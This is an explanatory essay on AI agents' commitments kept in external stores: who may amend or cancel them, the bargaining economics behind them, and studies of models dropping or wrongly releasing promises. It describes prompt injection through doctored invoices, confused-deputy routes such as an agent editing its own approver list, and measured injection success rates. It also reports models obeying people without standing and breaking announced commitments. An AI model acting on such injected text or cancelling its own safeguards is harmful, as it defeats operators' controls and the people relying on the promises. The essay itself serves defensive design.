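# Who can change or cancel an AI agent's commitment when it is stored outside the model

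## Why commitments are stored outside the model, and what that leaves exposed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email, booking a room or paying an invoice, and ordinary software carries them out. A commitment is a promise that the agent will do something, or a restriction against its doing something, that another party relies on. The creditor is the party that relies on the commitment, and the operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and sets its rules.

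The idea is older than language models. *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2019) writes a commitment as a four-place relation, C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), meaning that the debtor undertakes to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent becomes true. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same tradition to chat assistants and adds a time window and a release condition, which it treats as part of a full statement of the commitment.

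Suppose a small company uses an AI agent to buy supplies. The agent reads supplier catalogues, emails and invoices, and places orders through a payment service. The company allows it to spend no more than 100 dollars per order, and the finance department relies on that limit. The easiest place to put the limit is in the instructions that the model reads before each task, but then the limit holds only if the model follows those instructions on every order.

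### Why a language model is a weak promise-keeper

A model on its own keeps nothing from one task to the next. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, describes the usual design as stateless by construction, meaning that the agent receives a task, acts on it and resets. Any information the model has about the limit must therefore be in its context, which is everything the model reads before it produces an output, including documents and messages written by others. If the surrounding software trims a long email thread and removes the sentence about the limit, the model has no other copy.

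Agents sometimes drop promises even within one conversation. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) scripted a team chat in which an assistant promised to do something once a condition held, such as booking a room once the agenda was final. Other messages followed before the condition came true. In runs where nobody had cancelled anything and the operator had given no rule about cancelling, the six models dropped the promise in 8% to 64% of cases. Some of these failures came from one request that left out the text of an announcement, which led some models to ask for the text instead of posting it. Wei and colleagues treat the figures as a baseline rate of forgetting.

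Some promises are impossible to keep from the moment the model makes them. Tang and colleagues gave models requests such as a reminder for the next morning, with no tools and no information about when the model would run again. Four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses, mostly by promising something the software had no way to carry out. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4%, though it also judged its own replies. Better models mostly avoid this by declining or asking a question first.

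A model's output also varies because the model draws each fragment of text from a probability distribution, so the same context can lead to an order for 95 on one run and 140 on the next. Operators can reduce this variation but often cannot remove it. When Tang and colleagues called their judge model repeatedly, they got identical outputs, but the interface offered no setting that guaranteed this. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) handled the variation by taking five samples per decision and counting the most common answer. They put nine frontier models into simple economic games, showed each model a public announcement of what it would do, and then let it choose in private. The models departed from the announced action in 56.6% of scenarios. The researchers wrote the announcements and attached no penalty to breaking them, so the figure is a poor guide to how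 often a deployed agent breaks its own commitments, but it does show that a statement in the context may constrain the next action only loosely.

Variation in a model's responses matters most when someone is deliberately looking for the runs in which it fails. Prompt injection is text that an outsider places in the context and that the model follows as an instruction. For example, a fraudulent supplier can add a paragraph to an invoice saying that finance has raised the spending limit. If the first wording fails, the supplier can send another invoice the next day. A human buyer would probably grow suspicious by the third invoice, but a stateless model keeps no record of earlier attempts, so even a thousand failures don't make it more likely to reject the next one.

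### What a commitment store fixes

The remedy is to move the limit from the conversation to a commitment store, which is a registry, settings file, ledger or contract outside the model. When the payment service receives a request to pay an amount *a*, it looks up the stored limit *L* and refuses if *a* is greater than *L*. It does not read the invoice or the model's reasons, so it refuses an order for 140 whether the model lost track of the limit, produced a bad output by chance or was misled by the fraudulent supplier.

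*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a more elaborate version, with a supply-chain agent as its example. The agent reads the inventory, a vendor's certificate, a spending policy and a manager's approval, and then proposes an order. A deterministic gate, which always gives the same answer for the same input, decides whether the order goes through. He and Yu's prototype blocked every anomaly they injected and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per transaction, a negligible delay for purchasing.

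A gate can check only the conditions written into its rules, as He and Yu point out, so the purchasing agent can still buy a 120-dollar item as two 60-dollar orders unless the rules cover splitting. External storage also works better for restrictions than for promises. The payment service can block an order by itself, but a stored promise to reorder paper on Friday needs something to trigger it on Friday. When Tang and colleagues gave their open-weight models a scheduler, the models still didn't call it for 7.6% of the promises that needed it, excluding replies that were mainly questions to the user.

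### Four powers, and three things they can do

A company needs to be able to change its limits, because prices rise and the office may need a chair that costs 140. The store therefore has an amendment channel, which consists of all the operations that can change or cancel a stored commitment and the conditions each requires. Using the channel takes four separate powers: proposing a change, approving it, applying it to the store, and recording that it happened. In the example, the agent might draft a request to raise the limit to 150, the finance manager might approve it, the settings service would write the new number, and a log would record the old and new limits, the time, and the names of those involved.

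Organisations already split up changes to their computer systems in much this way. Under a control from the American standards institute NIST, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, an organisation reviews and approves proposed changes, implements the approved ones and keeps records of them. The commentary in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3* mentions standing boards that approve changes. Designers of agent software have begun to build the same separation into their programs. In *XFlow* (2026), a system for running workflows with several agents, a value passes from proposed to validated to committed, and can wait between these stages for a human decision. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attaches the actor, the agreement version, the event type and the supporting evidence to every change in a commitment.

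Separating the powers to propose, approve and apply changes does little if an agent can both propose and apply them, because it can then act without approval even when the rules require it. An approval can also fail to match what the software then does. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined seventeen security advisories from three deployed agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In twelve, the approval did not cover the effect that the software executed. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts it depended on had changed.

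What passes through the channel can be an amendment, which replaces the terms of the commitment with new ones, or a revocation, which cancels the commitment so that it no longer binds. Suspension is different in kind. It stops an action for now without cancelling the commitment behind it. The effects on the purchasing agent look like this:

| Operation | Stored limit afterwards | An order for 60 | An order for 140 |
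|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment to 150 | 150 | goes through | goes through |
| Revocation of the limit | none | goes through | goes through |
| Suspension of purchasing | 100 | waits | waits |

An operator can let almost anyone suspend purchasing, since the worst result is a late delivery. Suspending a spending limit is riskier. In the life cycle that Telang and colleagues set out, a debtor may suspend a commitment and later reactivate it, and the commitment is not active while it is pending. If the commitment were a spending limit, the agent could spend past it until someone reactivated it. A "suspend" button on a control panel may stop the purchasing or lift the limit, and the operator should find out which.

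Telang and colleagues also assign the operations to different parties: the debtor may create, cancel, suspend or reactivate a commitment, and only the creditor may release the debtor from it. If the debtor cancels after the antecedent has come true, the commitment counts as violated. The authority to release an agent from a particular commitment is called standing. *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (2026), a design for a registry of agents, likewise treats update, suspension, recovery and revocation as distinct changes of state, each with a cause that others can verify. There is little research on such operations. In the literature on agents' permissions, Ding and colleagues found many ways to grant and check a permission but almost none to revoke one while the agent is running.

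### How the agent becomes the way in

Suppose the operator is tired of approving every chair purchase and lets the purchasing agent manage its own limit when circumstances call for it. This creates a weakness that involves only a few steps.

1. The store enforces the limit exactly. While it stands at 100, no text can get an order for 140 through.
2. The agent may file a cancellation, and the cancellation takes effect.
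3. Whether the agent files it depends on the model's output, and so on the context.
4. Outsiders write part of the context.
5. Whoever controls that part can therefore try to make the agent file the cancellation.

Once the agent has filed the change, the payment service no longer enforces a limit. Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy, in which an intermediary uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Here, the fraudulent supplier has no login to the settings service, so it acts through the agent, which does. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) classes prompt injection as a form of confused deputy.

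How likely is the attempt to work? Let *p* be the probability that one adversarial context, here one doctored invoice, makes the agent file the cancellation. The try fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, the probability that at least one invoice succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The supplier has an even chance of success with 693 invoices. If a better model cuts *p* to 0.0001, the probability for 1,000 invoices falls to 9.5%, but with 10,000 invoices it is 63% again.

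The right measure is whether at least one attack succeeds, because a cancellation lasts. If the limit is only in the prompt, an invoice that fools the model causes one bad order, and the limit is back in place for the next task. If an invoice gets a stored limit cancelled, every later order is made without it until someone notices. Against this attacker, a store that the agent can freely edit may well be worse than a sentence in the prompt.

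The independence assumption overstates the attacker's chances. Several published tests report prompt injection success rates by number of tries, so the formula can be compared with actual results. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for GPT 5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers an older Anthropic model, and VentureBeat reports figures for its successor, Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

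| Model | One try | Number of tries | Measured success | Success if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |

The measured rates rise with the number of tries but stay below what the formula predicts, and far below it at a hundred tries or more. This is probably because the one-try figure averages over situations of very different difficulty. If half the test situations were immune and the other half had a rate of 2*p*, the overall rate would level off at 50% no matter how many tries the attacker made. The formula therefore overestimates the chance of success against a hard target. An attacker who has found an easy target, or who learns from each failure, could succeed as often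 as the formula predicts or more often. The setting matters as much as the model. According to VentureBeat, the same Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment.

Newer models are much harder to fool. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within fifteen attempts, a tenth of the rate for GPT 5.6 Sol, and Anthropic describes its later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external test of this type. For browser agents, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample, that result is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%, and a determined attacker can make more than 129 attempts. According to the post on Schneier on Security, nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but defenders are getting much better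 at blocking it in specific cases. The tests also combine many attacker goals, so the success rate for getting an agent to cancel its own spending limit could be much higher or lower than these figures.

### Strength is the easiest route

A stored commitment is only as strong as the easiest way to change it, including ways that first alter the rules for change. Even a limit that the payment service enforces without exception is weak if an attacker can easily raise it. If *R* is the set of all sequences of steps that end with the limit raised, cancelled or ignored, and *c*(*r*) is how hard the sequence *r* is for the attacker, the limit's strength is the smallest *c*(*r*) for any *r* in *R*.

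Say the company now requires two managers to approve any change to the limit, but keeps the list of approvers in a settings file that the agent can edit. Deceiving both managers would be harder for the attacker than getting the agent to add two new names to the list and having those two approve the change. Adding a third manager would not help, because this attack bypasses the managers. Similarly, if the agent can edit the setting that determines which store the payment service consults, it can get around the limit by switching to a different store, without cancelling anything. On a blockchain, a single key that can replace a contract's code creates a similar weakness.

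The easiest route also depends on who is attacking. A supplier who can only send invoices has to go through the agent, but an employee with the finance manager's password can bypass it. Figures for prompt injection cover only attacks that go through the agent.

### Where the argument can be blocked

The argument applies only when an agent's filing takes effect, the effect is in the direction the attacker wants, and the filing is based on what the model has read. An operator can remove any one of these conditions.

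The simplest measure is to let the agent propose changes but not make them. In *L3M* (2026), a design for the software around an agent, the runtime issues a separate token for each thing the agent may do, and a tool without the right token cannot express the call. Injected text can then change what the model requests but not what it is allowed to do. For example, a purchasing agent without a token for the settings service can request a higher limit but cannot set one. Surapani and colleagues, working from access control, similarly argue that software outside the model should check each tool call against the authority that a human or the operator delegated, and should consider where the content behind the call came from. The attacker's remaining target is the approver, who may see little beyond what the agent has drafted.

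A more permissive arrangement lets the agent lower the limit by itself but not raise it. He and Yu's gate enforces both the mandatory policy and any conditions the agent adds, so the agent can add or tighten obligations but cannot omit, replace or weaken a mandatory one. For the purchasing agent, the effective limit would be the smaller of 100 and the agent's own figure. Ding and colleagues call a related principle authority monotonicity: authority may narrow over time but must never silently widen again. However, an attacker or a mistake can reduce the limit to zero, and the agent cannot raise it again. If the company has promised a customer delivery by Friday, a limit of zero makes it break that promise. It is clear which direction is tighter for a spending cap, but it may not be for two promises that compete for the same budget.

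The operator can also let the agent file changes in either direction, provided that each carries evidence the context cannot supply. A signature made on the finance manager's own device could count, but an email saying that finance has approved does not, since anyone can type it. Santos-Grueiro also requires that, at the moment of the change, a live grant is bound to that exact effect and the facts it rests on still hold. An approval to go from 100 to 150 for one chair would then not cover a cancellation, or a second chair next month. In a test with five models whose prompt stated the authorisation rule, timely notice that an approval had changed prevented nearly all unauthorised effects for GPT, Fable and Sonnet, but fewer for Qwen and Gemma. The enforced check does not depend on the model in this way, but it does depend on honest issuers of approvals and on keeping the evidence away from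 the agent. If the finance manager's one-time approval code arrives in an inbox that the purchasing agent reads, the context can supply it.

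## What a promise is worth when it can be cancelled

The fraudulent supplier wants to remove the purchasing agent's limit, but most people who deal with an agent just need to decide whether to rely on what it has promised. They must decide before anything has gone wrong, and the answer depends on how easily someone, including the operator, could cancel the promise later. Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly for human negotiators and firms.

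### Schelling's bargaining agent

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. In his main example, a buyer values a house at 20,000 dollars and wants to pay 16,000. Calling 16,000 a final offer achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would rather pay 19,000 than lose the house. But if the buyer is an agent whose board of directors has authorised no more than 16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, a seller who knows this can only take 16,000 or keep the house.

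The tactic works only if the instructions are hard to change and the seller can see that they are. If the seller doesn't know about the directors' rule, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. Schelling also gives the example of trucks that carry a sign reading "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control". The lock keeps the driver from opening the truck under threat, and a robber who reads the sign knows that threats are pointless. Similarly, a supplier has little to gain from pressuring a purchasing agent that it knows cannot change its own limit.

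Schelling also considered a buyer who bets a third party that he will not pay more than 16,000, and forfeits 5,000 if he does. The seller can get around this by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer and threatening otherwise to sell at 16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The bet only moves the negotiation to the third party, which helps the buyer if that person is harder to reach or has less reason to give in. Bets with many people would be safer, because the seller would have to negotiate with all of them.

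### A line back to the principal

Now suppose the agent can phone the directors. When it refuses to go above 16,000, the seller's best reply is to tell it to ask them for 19,000. The directors may well agree, since they gain 1,000 by agreeing and nothing by losing the house. If the delay costs the seller 200 and the offer of 16,000 stays open, the demand is worthwhile whenever the chance of agreement exceeds 200/3,000, or about 7%. If the delay costs 2,000, the chance must exceed about 67%. The directors can still refuse, but they are now bargaining with the seller themselves, and the agent's instructions no longer help them.

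The cost of changing or cancelling a commitment determines how much of its bargaining advantage survives. *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, by Bester and Sákovics, models a seller's intermediary who can break off talks with a buyer to renegotiate his instructions. In that model, the time this takes preserves some of the commitment. In Muthoo's *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (1996), both sides can revoke their demands at a cost, and a bargainer's share rises with her marginal cost of revoking.

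An AI agent can usually request a higher limit just by sending a message, and the finance manager can approve it by pressing a button. Letting the agent propose a higher limit but not set one is a good defence against prompt injection, but it weakens the company's bargaining position, because a supplier who learns about the arrangement can quote 120 and tell the agent to ask for a higher limit. The company could consider such requests only once a month, but then it would also wait up to a month for a chair it really needs.

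People seem to use the power to commit less aggressively than theory predicts. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants divided 12 euros. In one version, the responder could first lock in a minimum share, which the proposer saw before making an offer. Without an agreement, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so a purely self-interested responder should have locked in 10. Responders mostly locked in about half. The paper also describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose how much backing down would cost them. Proposers conceded more when that cost made the commitment credible.

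### How much risk a buyer can accept

The house seller would be glad to see the buyer's limit disappear, but a customer who holds a promise wants it to last. A promise that nobody can enforce may bring in no business. Schelling illustrates this with the "right" to be sued, which textbooks list among the legal privileges of corporations. No company wants a lawsuit, but lenders and customers are unlikely to deal with a company they could never sue.

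Suppose a buyer pays 10 in advance for something worth 15 and loses the payment if the seller's side cancels. If *q* is the probability of cancellation, the buyer's expected gain is

15(1 − *q*) − 10 = 5 − 15*q*.

Suppose a buyer pays 10 for a good worth 15 and loses the payment if the promise is cancelled. Paying is worthwhile only if the chance of cancellation, *q*, is below one third. The buyer gains 2 on average when *q* is 20% and loses 2.5 when it is 50%. For a good worth *v* at a price *c*, the threshold is 1 − *c*/*v*, so the buyer can accept less risk as the price approaches the good's value. At a price of 14, the buyer should refuse once the chance of cancellation reaches 1 in 15.

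This risk also costs sellers money, even those who never intend to cancel. If buyers estimate *q* at 40%, they will pay at most 9. If the item costs 6 to make and the seller won't accept less than 10, there is no sale and the seller forgoes a profit of 4.

The buyer has to count every way the promise could be cancelled, including a change of mind by the operator, a mistake by the agent and an attack by an outsider. If each malicious message has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, 406 independent attempts push *q* above one third, even if the seller is perfectly honest.

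### Contracts that the parties can rewrite

A natural response is to require a second signature for any cancellation. Whether this reassures the buyer depends on what the second signer wants.

*Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) analyses a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. The contract might commit the firm to produce so much that the competitor could not make a profit. But once the competitor has entered, the firm and its workers may both be better off with lower production, and nothing stops them from rewriting the contract. When everyone has the same information, the competitor foresees this and enters, so the contract fails to deter it.

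*Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) gives an example. A proposer can make a low offer, worth 1 to the responder, or a generous one, worth 3. Refusing the low offer leaves the responder with nothing, so she would normally accept it. To get the generous offer, she signs a contract to pay a third party, say, 2 if she accepts the low one. Accepting would now leave her with −1, so she would refuse, and a proposer who believes the contract will hold makes the generous offer.

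Suppose the low offer arrives anyway. If the responder and the third party keep the contract, the responder refuses the offer and they have nothing to share, leaving aside the third party's fixed fee. If they cancel it, the responder accepts and they have 1 to share. Both prefer to cancel, so a proposer who realises this makes the low offer from the start. The law does little to prevent this. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1990) points out that courts do not usually stop parties from replacing a contract when both agree.

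Contracts that outsiders cannot see raise a similar problem. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that such contracts do not work as commitments when some contract can solve the usual incentive problems between principal and agent, and the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expects these conditions to fail in most real cases. Terms that a principal writes only to motivate an agent or share risk may then also bind the agent towards others.

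Renegotiation can also break down. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's first example, the contract can hold if the third party cannot see which offer the proposer made. When the responder asks to rewrite the contract, the third party may suspect that the proposer made the generous offer and the responder only wants to pay less, and refuse. In their second example, the commitment collapses anyway. Dewatripont also found that some deterrence returns when the firm or its workers have private information.

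Requiring two approvers to change or cancel a stored commitment can protect the operator well while doing little for its customers. Two managers may catch a fraudulent invoice that one would miss. But if the company would profit from dropping a customer, both managers probably work towards the same goal, so a second manager's signature adds little protection and the customer's would add much more.

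Some proposals for cooperation between AI agents assume that nobody can rewrite the commitment. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains that a conditional commitment, such as "I will cooperate if you do", is enough to overcome the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In program equilibrium, each player submits a program that can read the other's code before acting. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) notes that this approach has a problem if someone can modify the code after the other player has read it. If an operator can replace the program at that point, the other side can't rely on what it read.

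### When outsiders cannot see who can cancel

A customer rarely knows who can change the commitments an operator stores for its AI agent. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which only the party offering a contract knows how tempting it will be to break it.

In Li's main example, a borrower offers an interest rate *r* and an investor decides how much to invest, *i*. The investment brings the borrower 2*i* and costs the investor *i* + *i*²/2. The borrower then either repays *i* + *ri* or defaults, in which case a court gives the investor the borrower's endowment, worth *θ*. A borrower with a larger endowment loses more by defaulting, so *θ* measures her commitment power.

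If the investor can see *θ* and expects repayment, he invests *i* = *r*. A strong borrower, with *θ* of at least 0.75, offers a rate of 0.5 and earns 0.25. A weak borrower with *θ* = 0.1 cannot credibly offer more than about 0.092, and earns about 0.083.

If the investor can't see *θ*, the weak borrower can copy the strong one's offer, take the money and default. Suppose both types offer 0.5 and the investor thinks there is an 80% chance that the borrower is strong. He then invests only 0.2. The strong borrower repays and earns 0.1, while the weak one defaults and earns 0.3.

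Li shows that this outcome is unstable. The strong borrower could offer a rate just under 0.2. If the investor trusted her, he would invest almost 0.2, and she would earn about 0.16. A weak borrower would earn slightly less than 0.3 from the new offer even if the investor trusted her completely, so she has no reason to make it. The investor should therefore conclude, by what is known as the Intuitive Criterion, that the new offer comes from a strong borrower, and this gives the strong borrower a reason to abandon the shared rate of 0.5. But if only strong borrowers made the new offer, weak ones would be better off copying it than revealing themselves, so that arrangement cannot last either.

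In the only stable outcome, both types offer 0.092 and earn 0.083, a third of what the strong borrower would earn if the investor could see her endowment. Li proves that, for a general class of contracts, every type earns what the type with the least commitment power would earn if everyone could identify it. This holds however rare that type is, as long as the investor cannot rule it out.

For commitment stores, the result suggests that a strict amendment channel gains an operator nothing with customers who cannot see it, because they will treat the operator like one that can cancel whenever it likes. The analogy is limited because Li models a deliberate default in a single transaction, whereas an attacker can cancel a promise that the operator wants to keep. Li also notes that earlier models of repeated relationships reach the opposite conclusion. In Li's numerical example, the stable outcome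 is worse for both borrowers and the investor than the one it replaces. The result also depends on the borrower choosing the terms. In the earlier example with a fixed price of 10, a buyer could rely on the average cancellation rate across sellers. If 80% of sellers never cancel and 20% always do, *q* is 20% and paying is still worthwhile.

Li's analysis of disclosure may be more useful in practice. Information about borrowers improves the outcome only if it sometimes rules out the weakest type. With credit ratings, each borrower gets the terms that suit the weakest borrower in her rating band. An operator that publishes its approval procedure but not who can change the list of approvers has not ruled out the worst case, since the strength of a commitment depends on the easiest way to change it. Proof that no single account can cancel the promise would rule out at least one bad case.

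### When an easier exit is better

Making commitments harder to cancel can also do harm, because a device that makes promises credible can do the same for threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of ransomware, which becomes more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that assistants with better ways to commit may get good results for their users at other people's expense. Being unable to make a binding promise can also protect someone. Schelling observed that a secret ballot protects voters who fear coercion, though it frustrates those who would like to sell their votes.

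Two parties' commitments can also conflict. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter, each bound by an offer once they sign it. If the buyer signs for 16,000 while the seller signs for 19,000, there is no sale, although both would have preferred any price in between. Two AI agents with irrevocable instructions could reach the same deadlock in seconds.

The most serious danger is a commitment based on a mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* discusses the Soviet Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Once triggered, it left little chance to override the launch. Giving people the right to override a system is not enough by itself. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to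 override the system, but they trusted it.

Ordinary commitments go out of date too. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls an agent rigid if it keeps to the actions its initial commitment allows even when none of them is appropriate any more. A trading agent might keep buying a company's shares because its first instruction predicted a takeover, even after market news contradicts the prediction. If nobody can amend the stored instruction, better judgement by the model won't help. Likewise, a blockchain contract that nobody can change keeps any mistakes in its code.

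A right to cancel for a fee can be better than either a free right to cancel or none. Take the item that costs 6 to make, sells for 10 and is worth 15 to the buyer, and suppose there is a 10% chance that the production cost jumps to 40. If the seller must deliver regardless, the average cost is 9.4 and the average profit is 0.6. If the seller may instead cancel and pay the buyer 15, the average cost falls to 6.9 and the average profit rises to 3.1. The buyer gains 5 in either case. An attacker who triggers the cancellation now harms the seller instead of the buyer, which gives the seller a reason to secure the amendment channel. If the seller can cancel the compensation too, the buyer is again unprotected, so the money should be held where the seller cannot withdraw it alone.

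The other safe way to cancel a commitment is for the party it protects to release the party that made it. Schelling's house buyer must not let the seller release him from his limit, because the limit is meant to hold off the seller. A promise to deliver goods is different because the customer would lose if it were cancelled. A customer who no longer wants the goods can release the seller without making the promise less reliable, provided the seller's software can tell the customer's release from a message from someone else.

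## An assistant's promises to a team: who can release it from them

An assistant in a shared chat channel makes promises to particular people, but everyone in the channel can write to it. Suppose Alice asks it to book a room called Maple for Friday once the agenda is final, and it agrees. Later her colleague Bob tells it not to book the room. If the assistant obeys him, Alice may have nowhere to hold her meeting. But if Alice had asked Bob to handle the booking and the assistant ignores him, it books a room nobody wants.

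### Who has standing

Wei and colleagues give a formal definition of standing, the authority to release an agent from a particular commitment. For a promise *c* that the agent owes to the creditor *y*, the people with standing are

St(*c*) = {*y*} ∪ {*z* : *y* named *z* to decide on *c*} ∪ {*z* : *π* lets *z* release *c*},

where *π* is the operator's policy. So Alice has standing over the room booking, as does anyone she names to decide about it and anyone the operator's policy authorises. Standing depends on the promise as well as the person. If the assistant has also promised Bob a sales report, Bob can release it from that promise and Alice cannot.

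The definition builds on older work about software agents. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, placed every commitment within a group, such as a company, whose norms apply to it. Either the creditor or the group can release the debtor. The group's policies may forbid the debtor to cancel, allow it at will, or allow it only once someone has cancelled another commitment. Singh regarded the terms for revoking a commitment as no less important than the terms for fulfilling it. In the same framework, a person has power over a commitment if the group has committed itself to changing it at that person's request. Alice's power to release the assistant therefore depends on the software that has to carry out her request.

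The philosopher David Owens argues that people have an interest in holding authority over what others do, and that a promise gives the promisee (the creditor) such authority. Taylor (2013), reviewing Owens's book *Shaping the Normative Landscape*, lists the promisee's power to release among the features of promising that this interest can explain. On Owens's view, a promise can bind even if keeping it benefits nobody, as when a friend has promised to repay a loan that the lender has written off and no longer cares about. Taylor thinks the rules of a shared social practice could explain such cases too. On this view, if Alice seems not to need the room anymore, the assistant has a reason to ask her but is not yet released from its promise.

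People can release themselves from some obligations they take on. *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation* calls these "commitments", a narrower sense of the word than the one used here.

Earlier work on agents with several users mostly settles conflicts by rank, so that the more senior person's instruction wins. An even simpler rule is to follow whoever spoke last. The rules disagree in several ordinary situations:

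| What happens | Standing | Higher rank wins | Last speaker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice cancels | drop | drop | drop |
| A colleague whom Alice named cancels | drop | keep | drop |
| Alice's manager cancels | keep | drop | drop |
| Another colleague cancels | keep | keep | drop |
| Alice cancels, then another colleague says to go ahead | drop | drop | keep |

If Bob reports that Alice no longer wants the room, the assistant should ask her, because his message is only evidence of what she decided. Anyone can point out a fact, such as Maple being closed on Friday, but the assistant should check it before dropping the promise.

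### The team-chat experiment

Wei and colleagues used a team chat to measure how often models forget a promise. The chat was part of a larger experiment with 1,440 scripted episodes, which combined fifteen conditions that varied who spoke and how, two operator policies, two waiting times, eight types of promise and three wordings of each. The researchers used a quarter of the episodes to tune their prompts and reported results on the other 1,080.

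In each episode, the model promises to carry out a request, and then either someone cancels it or nobody does. After one or twenty more steps of chatter and small tasks, the model receives an automated message that the condition holds. The researchers then record whether it calls the right tool with the right details. If the model asks the creditor at any point after the cancellation, it receives a truthful scripted answer, so it can resolve any doubt with one message.

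In half of the episodes, the operator's policy allows only the requester, or someone the requester has named, to cancel a request. Under this policy, managers do not have this authority by default, and the assistant should check other cancellations with the requester. The other half of the episodes have no policy on who may cancel a request.

A model makes what Wei and colleagues call an unauthorised release when it drops a promise on the word of someone without the authority to release it, and an override when it carries out a promise after a valid release. Neither error rate means much alone, because a model could avoid every unauthorised release by never dropping a promise, and every override by always dropping it.

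### Small models forget the release, larger ones obey the wrong person

Without a policy, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promise in 69% of runs after the creditor had directly cancelled it, and Gemma-4-12B did so in 39%. In the transcripts, Qwen typically acknowledges the cancellation, then books the room a few turns later when the agenda becomes final.

Two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol, never made this mistake when the creditor cancelled directly. But when an ordinary colleague told them to cancel, they dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively, mostly without asking anyone. When the creditor's manager told them to, they dropped it in 97% and 100% of runs. Some of these runs would have failed anyway, since the two models also dropped 31% and 17% of promises that nobody had cancelled. All of GPT-6.1 Sol's drops without a cancellation came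 from the request that left out the text of an announcement.

GPT-6.1 Sol was more careful when the message left room for doubt. It consulted the creditor after 92% of hints and 89% of second-hand reports from a colleague, but never after a second-hand report from the manager. Letting the smaller models reason before answering made them behave more like the larger ones. With reasoning, Gemma's override rate, counting releases by both creditors and their delegates, fell from 53% to 9%. Its rate of unauthorised releases, after subtracting ordinary forgetting, rose from 11% to 46%.

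Five of the six models also usually let an uninvolved colleague revive a promise that the creditor had cancelled. When the colleague said to go ahead after all, these models did so in 67% to 100% of runs, compared with 8% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Many models acted without waiting for the original condition to be met, including Qwen3.5-9B in 83% of its runs. If the promise was to order monitor arms, the company would get equipment that the person who requested it had already turned down.

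Stating the policy helped the larger models a lot. The share of runs handled correctly rose from 35% to 63% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 50% to 81% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The policy helped much less with small models that had lost track of a release, and Qwen3.5-9B still obeyed the bystander in 89% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna got worse in one respect, as its override rate rose from 21% to 49%.

The results without a policy, unlike those with one, depend on the debatable assumption that a colleague has no authority to cancel unless someone grants it. In some teams anyone may cancel a room booking, and there a model is correct to cancel one when Bob tells it to. Wei and colleagues allow for this only with managers, whose direct and implied cancellations they leave out of the error rates when no policy applies.

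The workplace is also synthetic, with scripted English messages, and only the creditor replies. More importantly, every speaker is a legitimate colleague who writes under their real name and tries once. An attacker could pose as Alice or try a hundred wordings, but might not have an account in the workspace. The 89% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often a malicious message would succeed.

### A store that names the creditor but not the status

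To find out what the models were missing, Wei and colleagues showed them an accurate commitment store after every message. One version listed the promise, the creditor and any delegates. The other added a status line, which changed from "open" to "released" when someone with standing to cancel the promise did so. Neither version included the operator's policy. The table gives override rates.

| Model | No store | Store naming the creditor | Store with creditor and status |
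|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 63% | 24% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% | 74% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 47% | 58% |
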